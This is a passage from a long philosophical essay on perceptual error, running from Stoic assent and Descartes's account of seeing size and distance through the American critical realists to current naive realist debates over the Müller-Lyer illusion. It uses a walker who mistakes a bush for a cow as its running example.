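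Finally, psychologists may call vision active because of *constructive processing in the brain*. The visual system has to combine the ambiguous image on the retina with other information. In this sense vision is active long before the walker considers anything, and the contrast between passive senses and active judgement disappears. But processing alone does not assert anything either, just as a camera asserts nothing when it sharpens a picture. Experiments could help settle whether perceptual processing ends in something like acceptance.

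### Judgements that nobody chooses

The problem with treating judgement as voluntary extends beyond the walker's case. Anyone who looks at their own hand in daylight will believe that a hand is there, and cannot suspend that belief by trying. If perceptual judgement is as quick and unavoidable as seeing, it is hard to say why judging should count as an act and seeing should not.

The Stoics themselves described assent in ways that make it seem involuntary. Ioppolo (1990), in *Presentation and Assent*, cites Cicero's report that Zeno considered assent voluntary and within our power, but she also quotes Sextus's report that, according to the younger Stoics, a clear impression "all but seizes us by the hair" and pulls us to assent. The Stoics compared its effect to that of a weight on a pair of scales, which suggests that we do not choose to assent. They could still say that assent is ours because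 it depends on our character, and the wise man and the fool respond differently to the same crash. That makes assent the subject's own act, but it does not show that either man could have responded differently at the time.

Descartes has a similar difficulty with habit. He says that people form the habit of trusting appearances in childhood, before they can reason, and later do not notice themselves judging. A person can hardly withhold a judgement that they do not know they are making. Descartes can reply that an adult who has read the *Meditations* can notice the habit and break it. So the judgement is voluntary only indirectly, like an accent, which a person could change with effort over time.

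A defender of the judgement thesis can drop the appeal to choice and say instead that judgements are *answerable to reasons*. Suppose the farmer tells the walker that he planted a bush by that hedge last spring. The walker will stop believing there is a cow there, without choosing to. If the walker went on believing it, we could ask him why and criticise him for having no good answer. The bush may still look as much like a cow as before, but it would be silly to criticise him for that. On this account, the belief puts something forward and the look does not, because only the belief is open to challenge.

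Some beliefs resist reasons. A man may go on believing that his neighbours are spying on him, however often he is told that they are not, and his belief is still false. So the reply has to be that a judgement *ought* to change in response to reasons, even when it does not.

This is a better account of judgement than Descartes's appeal to the will, and it explains why the walker is responsible for his belief but not for how things look to him. It is less clear that the account supports premise 4. Even if nobody can fairly criticise the perceiver for an appearance, it doesn't follow that the appearance is accurate or that it has no accuracy condition. The defender must also claim that only states answerable to reasons can put something forward, and someone who thinks the stick's look presents it as bent will deny that claim.

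### Judgements built into seeing

Descartes's own theory of vision contains states that fit neither category. In the *Optics* (1637) he gives four ways in which we estimate distance. The eye changes shape to focus on near things. The two eyes and the object form a triangle, from which the mind can work out the distance much as a surveyor would. Objects nearer or farther than the one we are looking at seem less distinct, and their brightness helps us tell which are nearer. We may also already know an object's size.

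He considered all of these unreliable. The shape of the eye hardly changes for objects more than four or five feet away, and the triangle soon becomes too thin to help. For eyes 6.5 cm apart, the lines of sight meet at an angle of about 1.9 degrees on an object 2 m away, but at only 0.07 degrees at 50 m and 0.04 degrees at 100 m.

Errors about distance then produce errors about size. Descartes says that we judge size by comparing an object's image in the eye with our opinion of its distance. For small angles, this amounts to

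*apparent size* = *visual angle* × *registered distance*,

with the angle in radians. A bush 1.5 m across at 50 m has a visual angle of 0.03. If the walker's visual system registers it as 75 m away, it will look 2.25 m across, which is roughly the length of a cow. Descartes applies the idea to the sun and moon. He says that we register them as no more than one or two hundred feet away and therefore see them as one or two feet across at most. His numbers fit together well, since the sun's visual angle is about 0.0093, which gives 0.93 feet at a hundred feet and 1.86 feet at two hundred.

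Patterson calls the judgements that produce such looks "constructive" and contrasts them with the judgement that things are just as they look. An astronomer can learn the sun's true size and stop believing that it is as small as it looks. But it still looks just as small, so the constructive judgement remains. Some scholars think that Descartes regarded constructive judgements as habits too, because he compares astronomers who cannot help judging the sun to be small with people who cling to childhood opinions. Patterson replies that reflection can break a habit, though with difficulty, but cannot change how the sun looks. That error comes from the visual system's poor information about distance.

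For Descartes, this raises the question of why God would give people a visual system that routinely affirms falsehoods. His explanation of phantom pain does not easily extend to this case, because the sun looks small to everyone all the time, not only when the body is damaged. The judgement thesis has a problem even without God. If constructive judgements are real judgements, some judgements are not answerable to reasons and help to determine how things look. A false judgement would then be part of the appearance, which the distinction between appearing and judging was supposed to rule out.

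Alison Simmons, whose reading Patterson discusses, places these operations somewhere between perceiving an idea and affirming it, with no role for the will, which fits the fact that we cannot revise them. But if the resulting experience misrepresents the sun's size, something in perception is false before the perceiver judges.

The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, a later follower of Descartes, accepted that result. He wrote that natural judgements of distance and size occur "in us, independently of us, and even in spite of us", and held that God makes them for us. They are often false because our eyes serve to keep us alive rather than to tell us the truth, and we can survive without knowing the exact size of the moon. We are to blame only when we freely make a further judgement that agrees with a false natural one. Like the Stoics, he allows falsity before assent but holds that perceivers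 make a mistake only once they assent.

A defender of the judgement thesis can try to avoid this by denying that the sun's look is false. Perhaps the sun merely looks the way any bright disc half a degree wide would look, and people then judge that it is small. This may work for the sun, since few people could say how large it looks in feet. It is harder to believe about the Müller-Lyer lines, because the two lines have equal visual angles and one still looks longer.

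## Critical realism: error as a false assertion about an object

The critical realists thought that perceiving already involves a claim, whereas the judgement thesis treats perceiving and claiming as separate. On the critical realists' account, when the walker saw a cow by the hedge, he ascribed a character to something in the field, and he was mistaken because it did not have that character.

Seven American philosophers set out this theory in *Essays in Critical Realism* (1920): Durant Drake, Arthur Lovejoy, James Bissett Pratt, Arthur Rogers, George Santayana, Roy Wood Sellars and Charles Strong. They criticised one another's work and redrafted most of the essays several times. The theory takes its name from Sellars's 1916 book, *Critical Realism*. Boyd Bode, who favoured pragmatism, gave his review of the 1920 volume the same title.

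### From datum to object

According to Bode, the critical realists defined their position against three others. Naive realists think we intuit physical objects directly, which makes it hard to explain why one object looks different to different people. Supporters of what the critical realists called "copyism" think we have only mental copies of objects and must infer the objects themselves. The new realists, including Holt, identify what is present in experience with the object itself, so they have trouble explaining error. The critical realists wanted to agree with the naive realists that we know objects without inferring them, and with the copyists that an experience and its object are two different things.

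Their account of the walker would go like this:

1. Light from the bush affects the walker, and a mental state occurs in him.
2. A *datum* comes before his mind. The datum is a character, such as being a cow, and not an existing thing.
3. He affirms this character of something outside him, namely the thing by the hedge.
4. The affirmation is true if the thing has that character and false if it does not.

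The critical realists also called the datum an *essence*. Strong defines the essence of a percept as "its what divorced from its that", meaning what the thing is like, leaving out the fact that it exists. The critical realists compared essences to adjectives without nouns. The word "bent" describes nothing until someone says what is bent. An essence might characterise many things, one thing or nothing, and two walkers at the gate could have the same essence before their minds.

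A person knows an object by means of an essence, but the essence is not what they know. Santayana's example is a child reaching for the moon. If the child wanted the bright disc in its experience, the child would already have it and have no reason to reach. The child wants something farther away, and the disc is a sign of it.

A. G. Ramsperger, in the encyclopedia article *Critical Realism*, uses a tilted penny to explain error. The penny presents an elliptical image, but we take it to be round, often before we notice the ellipse. So there is an image (elliptical), a meaning (round) and a belief that a round object is out there. The belief is false if no object there has the character we meant.

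The same image can accompany a true belief or a false one. A penny turned 60 degrees away from face-on has an outline half as wide as it is high, because cos 60° = 0.5. An oval token with those proportions has the same outline when seen face-on. Someone who takes both for round discs is right about the penny and wrong about the token. The outline and the affirmed character are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the objects, not the image.

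### Why the datum cannot be the object

If the datum were the object, or a part of it, whatever was true of the datum would be true of the object. When someone looks at a stick half under water, the datum is bent, so the stick would have to be bent, but it is straight. Ramsperger adds the examples of double images and the toe that a patient still feels after losing the leg. If every such datum were a piece of the physical world, the world would contain everything that anyone has ever seemed to perceive, and it is hard to see how anyone could be wrong about it.

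The new realists could answer the contradiction as Holt did, by saying that both appearances belong to the stick under different conditions. But this answer removes the error as well as the contradiction. The bush really is cow-like from the gate at dusk, so a walker who perceived only that would have made no mistake. To explain the mistake, we need the further claim that the thing *is* a cow, and that claim can be false of the bush only if the bush is something other than the datum.

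Holt and the critical realists agree that what comes before the mind is not false on its own, and Santayana calls essences "inert". They disagree about whether the claim that can be false is part of perceiving. Holt treats it as a separate proposition, and the walker could in principle have had the image without it. Most of the critical realists hold that perceiving itself includes referring the datum to an outer thing, so someone who had the datum but referred it to nothing would not yet be perceiving.

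Hallucination is harder for the theory to explain, because the feverish walker in the empty field has a datum but no bush to affirm it of. Ramsperger's wording suggests a solution, since he describes the belief as being that a round object is out there. On that wording, the feverish walker affirms that there is a cow by the hedge, which is false because nothing there is a cow. The same wording covers the bush. But error would then no longer always consist in giving an object the wrong character, and the theory would need some other way to distinguish an illusion from a hallucination. Critical realists could distinguish them by what caused the mental state, which was a bush in one case and a fever in the other.

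### The blue cushion

The seven contributors admitted in two footnotes to one disagreement they could not settle, about where the character in the datum comes from. Three held that it is always a character of the mental state, so if a cushion looks blue to someone, that person's mental state must somehow include blue. The other four held that the character may also depend on what the mental state does in the person's life.

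Drake, one of the four, imagines seeing a cushion through tinted glasses, or in light so faint that it looks nearly black, and still perceiving it as a blue cushion. The mental state need not include blue. He concludes that the datum depends more on the perceiver's associations than on the actual character of the mental state. Ramsperger makes a related point about sympathy. A person can know how a friend's toothache feels without having toothache, so people can think of a character without having it themselves.

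Suppose someone has secretly replaced the blue cushion with a grey one. In the faint light the owner still sees a blue cushion, and their mental state may be exactly what it was yesterday. Today's perception is wrong although yesterday's was right, and in both cases the blue came from what the owner had learned about the room.

The disagreement affects what the walker can have perceived. It makes some sense to call a mental state dark or rounded, as a sensation might be, but very little to call it bovine. So on the first view, the datum was probably a dark, rounded shape, which the bush really had, and the cow came from a later thought. On Drake's view, being a cow could itself be the datum, because the walker had seen many cows lying by hedges and was getting ready to avoid one. Only Drake's view clearly makes the mistake about the bush a mistake in perceiving.

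Drake's version also makes perceptual error depend on a person's history. A visitor who had never seen a cow might stand at the same gate and have the same sensations, but make a different mistake or none.

### What the perceiver does in affirming

So far "affirm" has carried most of the weight, and the contributors explained it in different ways.

Roy Wood Sellars says that we do not infer a world outside us but "affirm it through the very pressure and suggestion of our experience". This fits ordinary seeing, which rarely feels like putting forward a theory. In his 1916 book he had described knowledge as an idea that a person accepts, together with a reference to something beyond the idea. He also says there that people acquire the notions of truth and error through disappointment, when something they accepted as knowledge turns out not to be. If this were meant to explain what a mistake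 is, it would face the same difficulty as Holt's contradictions, because the walker was wrong about the bush before anything disappointed him.

Sellars later described perception as a response in which an organism takes its sensation as the appearance of an outer object. In Ramsperger's summary, we look *with* our sensations, not *at* them. This description does not seem to exclude dogs, since a dog has sensations and has to deal with the things that cause them.

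Santayana says that the living creature contributes existence, which the essence does not contain. The psyche, by which he means the conscious, material organism, "takes alarm at that datum" and supposes that something substantial and possibly dangerous is there. On this account, a deer that bolts from the bush has affirmed something of it. Epictetus's wise man has apparently also affirmed something when he turns pale at a crash, although the Stoics denied that he had assented to anything.

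Santayana (1923), in *Scepticism and Animal Faith*, separates this basic reaction from the interpretations people add to it. His example is a rainbow, which people may take for an omen of fair weather or for the trace of a passing goddess. They do not reach these "dogmas" by examining the rainbow, and their original perception does not change. The walker's cow could belong to either level. Perhaps something large alarmed him and he then decided that it was a cow. In that case the alarm was accurate, because something large was there, and only the decision was false.

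Drake's account is the most mechanical of the three. He says that when a suitable mental state exists, "together with the readiness of the organism to act in a certain way", people say and feel that a datum has appeared, and that this is all there is to its being given. Strong similarly says that a sensation brings an object before the mind when the nervous system disposes the person to act with reference to the object rather than the sensation. The walker who reaches for the lead is acting with reference to the hedge, not to anything in his own eye.

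Frank Thilly's survey *Contemporary American Philosophy* merges two of these ideas. He reports the critical realists as holding that we have an irresistible feeling that the qualities belong to real objects, and also that we react to the qualities as if they existed. In people the feeling and the reaction usually occur together, but a machine could have one without the other. If the farmer bought a robot mower with a camera, and at dusk it slowed down and steered round the bush as it does for cows, it would have the readiness to act that Drake describes. But Drake adds this readiness to a mental state, so whether the mower satisfies his whole account depends on whether its internal state counts as mental. It would probably fail Santayana's standard, since he says that the datum borrows its apparent existence from "the momentum of the living mind", and the mower is not alive. Lovejoy would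 exclude it too, because he held that only a mind can have sensations and mean objects by them.

Readiness to act is also a poor guide to what someone has affirmed. The walker's detour would suit a bull or a patch of deep mud as well as a cow. He might also take it while thinking that the shape was probably a bush, because the long way round adds only five minutes. He would then be ready for a cow without having affirmed that there is one. Drake could add more dispositions, such as what the walker would say if asked, or how surprised he would be to find a bush. With enough of these, the account begins to distinguish belief from precaution, but it also begins to look more like an account of belief than of seeing.

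### Bode's dilemma

Bode asks what affirming adds to the datum. If it adds something to the content, the mind supplies part of what we perceive. That is Kant's theory, which Sellars had said the critical realists doubted. If it adds nothing, the affirmation is an empty form, and a character affirmed to exist is no different from one that is merely present. Bode quotes Hume's remark that thinking of something is the same as thinking of it as existing. He concludes that the affirmation on which the theory rests is "the little end of nothing, whittled down to a point".

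The best reply is that affirming an idea can make a difference without changing its content. A walker who wonders whether the thing by the hedge is a cow and a walker who is sure of it are thinking of the same state of affairs. If the thing is a bush, only the second walker is mistaken and would be surprised to find leaves. Hume himself says elsewhere in the *Treatise* that believing an idea changes the manner in which we conceive it without adding a further idea. So the remark that Bode quotes does not show that having an idea is the same as accepting it.

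The other side of the dilemma also has some merit. An essence is like an adjective, which isn't about anything until it has a subject. To get from "cow" to "the thing by the hedge is a cow", the walker must add a subject to the content, but this addition need not be Kantian. His eyes are pointing at the bush, light from the bush is causing his mental state, and he is about to walk around that spot. These facts could determine which thing he is seeing as a cow, without his mind supplying any category of existence.

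Bode's word "existence" covers both additions. The perceiver has to pick out a thing, and he has to accept that the thing has the character. Bode's dilemma is much weaker when we separate the two, but the separation gives the critical realist a new problem. The bush still looks like a cow to the walker who planted it, so he has a character and a thing to which it seems to belong, but he does not accept that the bush is a cow. If a character together with a thing is enough for accuracy or inaccuracy, then his experience is inaccurate although he has affirmed nothing false, which is the perceptual-content view. To avoid that view, the critical realist must say either that the walker does affirm, at some level, that the bush is a cow, or that nothing is false until the walker accepts it.

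Bode, a pragmatist, also objects that the critical realists' account doesn't need the external object. By their own account, we check a perception by using another sense, asking other people or comparing it with past experience. All of these give us more experiences, and Bode thinks we could describe this as a search for experiences that hold up. For the walker, "It was a bush" would then mean roughly that he would have found leaves if he had gone across. This gives the right answer even if he never goes. But the obvious explanation for why he would have found leaves is that a bush was there. A pragmatist can use that explanation in daily life, as everyone does, but then the bush seems to be more than a summary of possible experiences.

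Bode's last objection is that if we are given only essences, there is no room for anything that exists, including mental states. When we look inward for a sensation of blue, we find blue, perhaps along with some eye strain, and according to the theory these are also essences. The critical realists then have to infer their own mental states, although they had criticised the copyists for inferring physical objects. This is a fair criticism of their account of how we *know* that things exist. Santayana more or less accepts it, since he says that existence is never given and that knowledge involves a leap of faith. The objection is weaker against their account of error, because a theory can be right about what makes a belief false without giving anyone a way to prove that it is false.

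### A baby, an adult and a stick

The British philosopher C. D. Broad considered a baby and an adult who both see a stick that looks bent. The adult knows about refraction and believes that the stick is straight, while the baby doesn't and perhaps has no concept of a stick. If seeing something as bent means affirming that it is bent, it is hard to find an affirmation that both of them make.

A critical realist could say that the baby and the adult share only the datum. Both are presented with bentness, and the baby may affirm it of something while the adult does not. This is consistent, but it means that nothing in the adult's experience is false, and the theory becomes a version of the judgement thesis with essences added. It also makes the bent look hard to understand. Broad argued elsewhere that it is hard to explain how someone could seem to see bentness in a concrete case if nothing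 before the mind were actually bent. The critical realist can reply that people think about unicorns when there are none. But thinking about a bend is not like seeing one, and Strong's suggestion that an essence can have "sensible vividness" without existing did not convince Bode.

Or the critical realist could say that both of them affirm the bend, in an instinctive way that falls short of belief. The adult would then affirm that the stick is bent while believing that it is straight, which may be no more irrational than flinching at a film. Broad's later work gives this reply some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*, he warned in 1925 against making perception too intellectual. He thought that perception refers to outer things without inference, and that people at the purely perceptual level "do not have the special experience called 'belief'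 or 'judgment'". If so, babies and adults could share this kind of reference to objects. But "affirmation" is then a misleading name for it, since the word suggests answering yes to a question.

To most adults, a stick in water goes on looking bent despite what they know about water. This counts against a third possible reply, which compares the stick to a tilted penny. The penny's image is elliptical but adults perceive a round thing, so perhaps an adult who knows about water perceives a straight stick by means of a bent image. Some perceivers may eventually learn to see sticks in this way, but most adults do not correct for the water as they do for the penny's tilt.

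The instinctive version is the better reply for anyone who wants critical realism to be more than the judgement thesis, because it accepts that something in perception can be wrong while the perceiver's beliefs are right. However, it does not explain how a state below belief can amount to an assertion.

### Wilfrid Sellars on claims in experience

Roy Wood Sellars's son Wilfrid worked on this problem in the 1950s. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he attacks the idea that knowledge rests on a foundation of facts simply given to us. Part of his argument is an account of what people mean when they say how something looks.

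Sellars imagines John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John shows a friend a tie and says that it is green. The friend takes it outside, where it is plainly blue. After this happens a few times, John stops saying that such ties are green and learns to say that they *look* green. Sellars thinks that John's experience still contains the claim that the tie is green, but that John no longer endorses it. He does not think that John has begun to report a new kind of object, a green appearance.

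Endorsement can be partial. If the walker says, "I see that the thing by the hedge is a cow", he endorses the whole claim. If he says, "The thing by the hedge looks like a cow", he endorses only that something is by the hedge. If he says, "It looks as though there is a cow by the hedge", he need not endorse even that. The three sentences suit a case of seeing, an illusion and a hallucination respectively, and the experience may contain the same claim in all three cases. This account handles the empty field better than the critical realists did, because an experience can contain the claim that there is a cow by the hedge even when there is no bush to mistake for one.

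The person who endorses the claim is also not always the perceiver. When the farmer says that the walker *saw that* there was a cow, the farmer is also asserting that there was one. If he knows it was a bush, he will say only that the walker thought he saw a cow. So "seeing *that*" partly expresses the speaker's assessment of the experience, which explains why it cannot be mistaken in the way that seeing *as* can.

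Sellars's account works well for the adult looking at the stick, whose experience still contains the claim that the stick is bent, though he does not endorse it. The same is true of the planter looking at his own bush. The Stoics and the defenders of the judgement thesis would disagree about whether the unendorsed claim is false, as they do about any impression that nobody has accepted. Similarly, if an actor on stage at eight o'clock says that it is midnight, nobody has made a mistake, but the sentence is false if we apply it to the time in the theatre. Both sides can use Sellars's explanation of how a perceiver can decline to accept what an experience contains.

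Wilfrid Sellars holds that people must know what it is for something to *be* green before they can understand its looking green. A claim that a stick is bent likewise requires the concept of being bent. A baby without that concept could have sensations like the adult's, but its experience could not contain the same claim. Sellars therefore answers Broad by denying that the stick looks bent to the baby and the adult in the same sense. Many people will find this too strict, since a baby or a dog may well reach for the wrong place when it tries to grab the stick. That error at least suggests that its visual system has mislocated the end of the stick.

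### Two other theories with the same name

Roy Bhaskar's philosophy of science is also called critical realism, but it is a different theory. The Critical Realism Network's page *Critical Realism* traces it to his book *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), where he argues that science needs an account of what exists. Bhaskar was not trying to explain perceptual errors such as mistaking a bush for a cow.

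The Canadian Jesuit Bernard Lonergan developed a third critical realism, which does bear on perceptual error. He divides human knowing into experiencing, understanding and judging. A person at the gate experiences a dark shape, understands it as a cow, and then judges whether it is one. Someone who has the idea of a cow but is still wondering whether it is correct has reached understanding but not judgement, and so does not yet know anything about the hedge.

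Lonergan expects a lot of a judgement, as his favourite example shows. In *Self-Affirmation of the Knower*, a chapter of his book *Insight*, he asks whether correct judgements ever occur and answers by making one. He affirms that he is a knower, a single self that senses, perceives, imagines and so on. He makes this judgement at the end of a long enquiry, having considered the grounds for it, so it has little in common with the alarm of Santayana's creature.

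The walker took the bush for a cow in under a second, without asking himself whether it was one. Lonergan can say that the walker judged without weighing the evidence, which amounts to guessing, and a guess can be false. This places the error in judgement and means the walker could have done better, for example by stopping to look for a head or a tail. The account is less help with the deer, which bolted from the same shape and had no question to answer. If the deer got something wrong, its error cannot have been a judgement in Lonergan's sense.

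## Whether an illusion misrepresents or only misleads

The stick in water was a problem for the critical realists because it still looks bent to an adult who affirms that it is straight. The Müller-Lyer figure poses the same problem without refraction. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it, even to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

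### The argument from known illusions

Defenders of the perceptual-content view infer that the viewer's experience is itself inaccurate, since no false judgement is left to blame:

1. The lines look unequal to an informed viewer, although they are equal.
2. When something looks to a person other than it is, some state of that person's mind misrepresents it.
3. The informed viewer makes no false judgement about the lengths.
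4. Therefore, the viewer's experience misrepresents the lengths.

Phillips (2016), in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Michael Tye. Tye says an illusory experience is intuitively inaccurate because the object is not as it appears. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the experience has a content, which includes the object and its apparent properties.

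Premise 2 is too strong as it stands. A cloud can look like a camel to a child who never takes it for anything but a cloud, and nothing in the child's mind misrepresents the cloud. So the premise has to be about things that look *to be* some way, not things that merely look *like* something else. The lines seem to be the first sort. The bush may be more like the cloud to the walker who planted it.

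Philosophers who think that appearances only mislead reject premise 2 even with this restriction. Others reject premise 3 because they think perceiving something is already believing it.

### Austin and Travis on silent senses

In his lectures on perception, published as *Sense and Sensibilia* in 1962, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin called the senses "dumb". He was objecting to the long-standing philosophical talk of the testimony of the senses, because he thought the senses do not testify to anything, true or false. Travis (2004), in *The Silence of the Senses*, develops this objection into an argument against the view that an experience has a face value, which the perceiver can accept or reject. He argues that nothing in an experience represents anything as so, except insofar as perceivers represent things to themselves.

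If an experience did have a face value, something would have to determine what it was. Travis thinks that the way things look, which is the obvious candidate, cannot do this. His later book *Perception* distinguishes two kinds of look. One is a thing's *visual look*, which it shares with whatever it visually resembles. At dusk the bush looks like a cow lying down, but it also looks like a bush at dusk, a boulder and a cow cut out of plywood. The resemblances do not determine which of these would have to be by the hedge for the walker's experience to be accurate.

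We report a *thinkable look* when we say something such as "It looks as if someone has left a cow out". Such a look does have a single accuracy condition. But the farmer could say the same thing if he found an open gate and fresh hoofprints and saw no cow-like shape. The remark expresses what he takes the evidence to show, which is close to a judgement. Avner Baz accordingly reads Travis as holding that determinate content arises only when someone judges things to be a certain way.

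Travis anticipates the reply that "looks as if a cow is there" might mean "is represented as a cow's being there". In a passage quoted in *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* (2017), he says this would be cheating, because looks in that sense could not enable a perceiver to recognise the content of an experience. But perhaps perceivers don't need to recognise the content from looks. Something else might fix it, such as what the visual system has the function of detecting.

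Travis's argument is stronger for the bush than for the lines. The lines also resemble more than one thing, both unequal lines and equal lines with fins. But experimenters can ask people to adjust a plain line until it matches a finned one. If a viewer sets the plain line to 5.5 cm to match a 5 cm shaft, the shaft looks to have a fairly definite length. Travis could call this one more resemblance, but he would then have to explain why it prevails over the others even when the viewer knows the shaft's true length. A review of *Perception* calls his objection powerful but not wholly decisive.

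### Brewer on relevant similarities

Bill Brewer, a naïve realist, denies that experience represents anything. On his account, an object looks a certain way if it has "visually relevant similarities" to typical things that are that way. These include similarities in how the objects reflect light and how the visual system processes it.

This account fits the example of the bush well. At dusk the bush really resembles a cow, because it is about the right size and shape and the dim light hides its colour and the gaps between its leaves. The walker saw the bush, and the resemblance explains why he took it for a cow, so we do not need to suppose that his experience was false.

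Antony, in *The Openness of Illusions*, describes a similar case in which she sees her dog Freya lolling on the lawn, then looks again after the dog has gone and takes a play of shadows for Freya. No dog is there to give the second experience its dog-like character. Antony attributes that character to assumptions that the visual system always has to add to the ambiguous image on the retina. Accurate perceptions depend on these assumptions as much as illusions do, so she concludes that both are equally "open" to the world. This supports Brewer's claim that an illusion is ordinary contact with an object, but it also means that the shadows alone do not explain why they looked like a dog.

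Brewer explains the Müller-Lyer lines in terms of distance. Two equal lines on a page span the same visual angle as a shorter line nearby and a longer one farther away. The fins resemble the corners of rooms and buildings, which supposedly makes this match relevant to the visual system. The psychologist Richard Gregory had proposed the same explanation in the 1960s.

Millar objects that two equal lines at the same distance also have equal visual angles, so the angles do not suggest inequality. He adds that the illusion persists when circles replace the fins. Phillips thinks the circles prove little on their own, since different mechanisms may produce the illusion in the two figures, or the line may seem to continue behind the circles and so look farther away. But he finds other evidence against Gregory. For example, the illusion persists with three-dimensional objects that people can view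 freely. It also weakens once the fins are longer than half the shaft, although such proportions are common where walls meet ceilings.

The failure of this explanation does not refute Brewer's general approach, because some other similarity might be responsible. No explanation of the illusion is generally accepted. Prinzmetal and colleagues wrote in 2001, "We frankly have no idea of the cause of the Müller-Lyer illusion".

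### Genone on appearances as properties of objects

Austin said that in remarking that petrol looks like water, "I am not disclosing a fact about myself, but about petrol". Genone's *Appearance and Illusion* develops this into a theory that appearances are properties objects have because of their shape, size and colour and the conditions around them. A white wall in yellow light and a yellow wall in white light have different appearances, even if a viewer can't tell them apart. On this view, perception reveals the appearance that is there, and any error lies in what the viewer concludes from it.

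On this theory, the bush at dusk had an appearance of its own, which the walker could not distinguish from a cow's. He might have told them apart with more experience of bushes in poor light. Genone says that a painter or cinematographer, who knows how lighting affects colour, may see the white wall in yellow light without judging it to be yellow.

Genone treats the Müller-Lyer lines in the same way. Their relation to the fins gives them an appearance that a viewer may be unable to tell from that of two unequal lines without fins. He explains such failures by the viewer's acuity, attention and background knowledge. But the lines still look unequal to a viewer who knows they are equal and attends closely. Her eyesight is also good enough, since people can distinguish plain lines that differ by much less than these seem to. The lines bear the same relation to the fins when someone measures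 them with a ruler and finds them equal. So the apparent inequality seems to depend on how the viewer's visual system responds to the figure.

### Millar's objection and the replies

Millar argues more generally that an object's actual properties do not explain how it looks in an illusion. His example is a circular object that looks elliptical through a hidden distorting lens. William Fish, another naïve realist, says that the lens merely prevents the viewer from seeing the object's shape. The viewer then automatically judges that it is elliptical, and mistakes this judgement for part of the experience.

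Millar replies that the viewer can see where the object's colour ends and the background begins, and that seeing this boundary involves seeing a shape. The shape in the experience is elliptical, and the object does not have that shape. He adds that lenses of slightly different strengths would produce experiences the viewer could tell apart. The viewer is unlikely to have a separate concept for each ellipse, so differences in judgement do not easily explain why the viewer could tell them apart.

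Millar also objects to Genone's theory, which treats looks as properties of objects. On this theory, someone who views a circular object through a lens sees a look that consists in being circular and reflecting light that the lens refracts. Millar asks why, if she sees this look, she cannot tell the object from an ellipse. He also argues that seeing a look typical of ellipses is not enough for an illusion, because people can notice that a tilted penny has such a look while still seeing the penny as round. Similarly, if James has an accent typical of Australians but is not Australian, someone who notices the accent has not misheard him.

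The example of the accent is a weak objection to these accounts of the bush, since the planter notices that his bush resembles a cow and plausibly makes no error at all. It is a stronger objection in the case of the lines, because noticing that two equal lines have something in common with unequal ones is different from having them look unequal.

Phillips replies with M. G. F. Martin's account of looks. According to Martin, an object's look is just its visible properties, such as size, shape and colour, and the object looks elliptical if its look is relevantly similar to the characteristic look of elliptical things. The similarity may be relevant because of how the object *strikes* us. Through the lens, the object's round shape strikes the viewer as more like an ellipse than like anything else, whereas the tilted penny's does not. So the experience need not contain an ellipse. Phillips thinks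 Millar overlooked this possibility when he dismissed Martin's account.

French and Phillips (2020), in *Austerity and Illusion*, defend a similar position, using a red car that looks orange under streetlights. They say that the viewer sees the same redness under streetlights as in daylight, but in a different way. Under the streetlights it strikes her as more like orange than anything else, probably because the light reaching her eye is similar to the light from an orange car in daylight. French and Phillips reject their opponents' assumption that if two experiences feel different, they must present different things. If that were true, something besides the car and its redness would have to account for the orange, because seeing the car under streetlights feels different from seeing it in daylight.

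If the car's orange look is just its red colour, then the car also has an orange look at noon, which sounds odd. French and Phillips accept this consequence and cite Martin's explanation that "the car looks orange" may be true at noon but inappropriate to say.

The reply also depends on what it is for something to strike us in a certain way. Phillips grants that it is natural to think of such responses as representational, though he denies that this gives visual experience a content. If the informed viewer's response represents the lines as unequal, then something in her misrepresents them although she has not judged falsely. Defenders of the perceptual-content view would then be right that misrepresentation can occur without false judgement, even if they were wrong to locate it in visual experience. The naïve realist can answer that the response is only an inclination to judge that the lines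 are unequal, and that an inclination to judge falsely is not itself false.

### What experiments on the lines can show

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well people can tell stimuli apart from how readily they give one answer or another. Suppose that people see lines of 5 cm and 7 cm, one at a time, and must call each one "short" or "long". A line of length *L* produces an internal effect that varies randomly around *L* with standard deviation *σ*, and the viewer says "long" whenever the effect exceeds a criterion *c*. Then

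*P*("long") = Φ((*L* − *c*)/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *σ* is 1 cm and *c* is 6 cm, the viewer will call 16 per cent of the shorter lines and 84 per cent of the longer ones "long".

Suppose we add outward fins that increase the internal effect of every line by 0.5 cm. The figures rise to 31 and 93 per cent. They would rise by the same amount if the fins instead lowered the criterion to 5.5 cm, because only the difference between the internal effect and the criterion matters. In either case, the viewer's *sensitivity*, which is the distance between the average effects of the two lengths, stays the same. According to Phillips, studies by Morgan and colleagues (1990) and Witt and colleagues (2015) found that fins shift people's answers without changing their sensitivity.

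A shift in the internal effects fits the perceptual-content view, since the visual system would then respond to a 5 cm line as it normally responds to a longer one. A shift in the criterion seems to fit the judgement thesis. Both research groups rejected the idea that the illusion occurs only in judgement, because they took the illusion to be obviously perceptual. But whether it is perceptual is the point in dispute, and the subjects' answers alone cannot settle it.

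Phillips gives two interpretations that a naïve realist could accept. One is that people may be responding to the size of the whole figure, which the outward fins do increase, while trying to judge the shaft. Mundy (2014) tested a related idea with large letters made up of small ones. The illusion was stronger in people who had just spent five minutes reading out the large letters and weaker in those who had read out the small ones. This suggests that attention to the whole contributes to the effect. But inward fins do not make a figure shorter overall than a plain line, as Phillips notes, so the simplest version of the idea does not explain why they make the shaft look shorter.

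Alternatively, the fins may change the criterion without the viewer choosing to change it. In a study by Morgan and colleagues (2012), people judged whether the middle of three dots lay to the left or right of the others. They could deliberately adopt an odd criterion, as if comparing the dots with a curve, without losing sensitivity. Phillips calls such a criterion unnatural, because people return to a straight line as soon as they stop trying. He suggests that the fins change which criterion is natural, and that this counts as a change in how the viewer sees the lines.

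He does not explain further, at the level of the person, what makes a criterion natural. He points out that his opponents also leave it to vision science to explain why experience misrepresents the lines in one way rather than another. So the experiments do not yet favour either side, though they count against any theory on which the viewer simply chooses how to answer.

### Perceiving as believing

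Anyone who denies premise 3 must attribute a false belief to someone who sincerely says that the lines are equal. David Armstrong (1968) and George Pitcher (1971) tried to explain perception in terms of belief. To account for known illusions, Armstrong said that things look to us as we would judge them to be if we set aside what else we knew. On this view, a viewer who has measured the lines does not judge them unequal, but would if she had never measured them.

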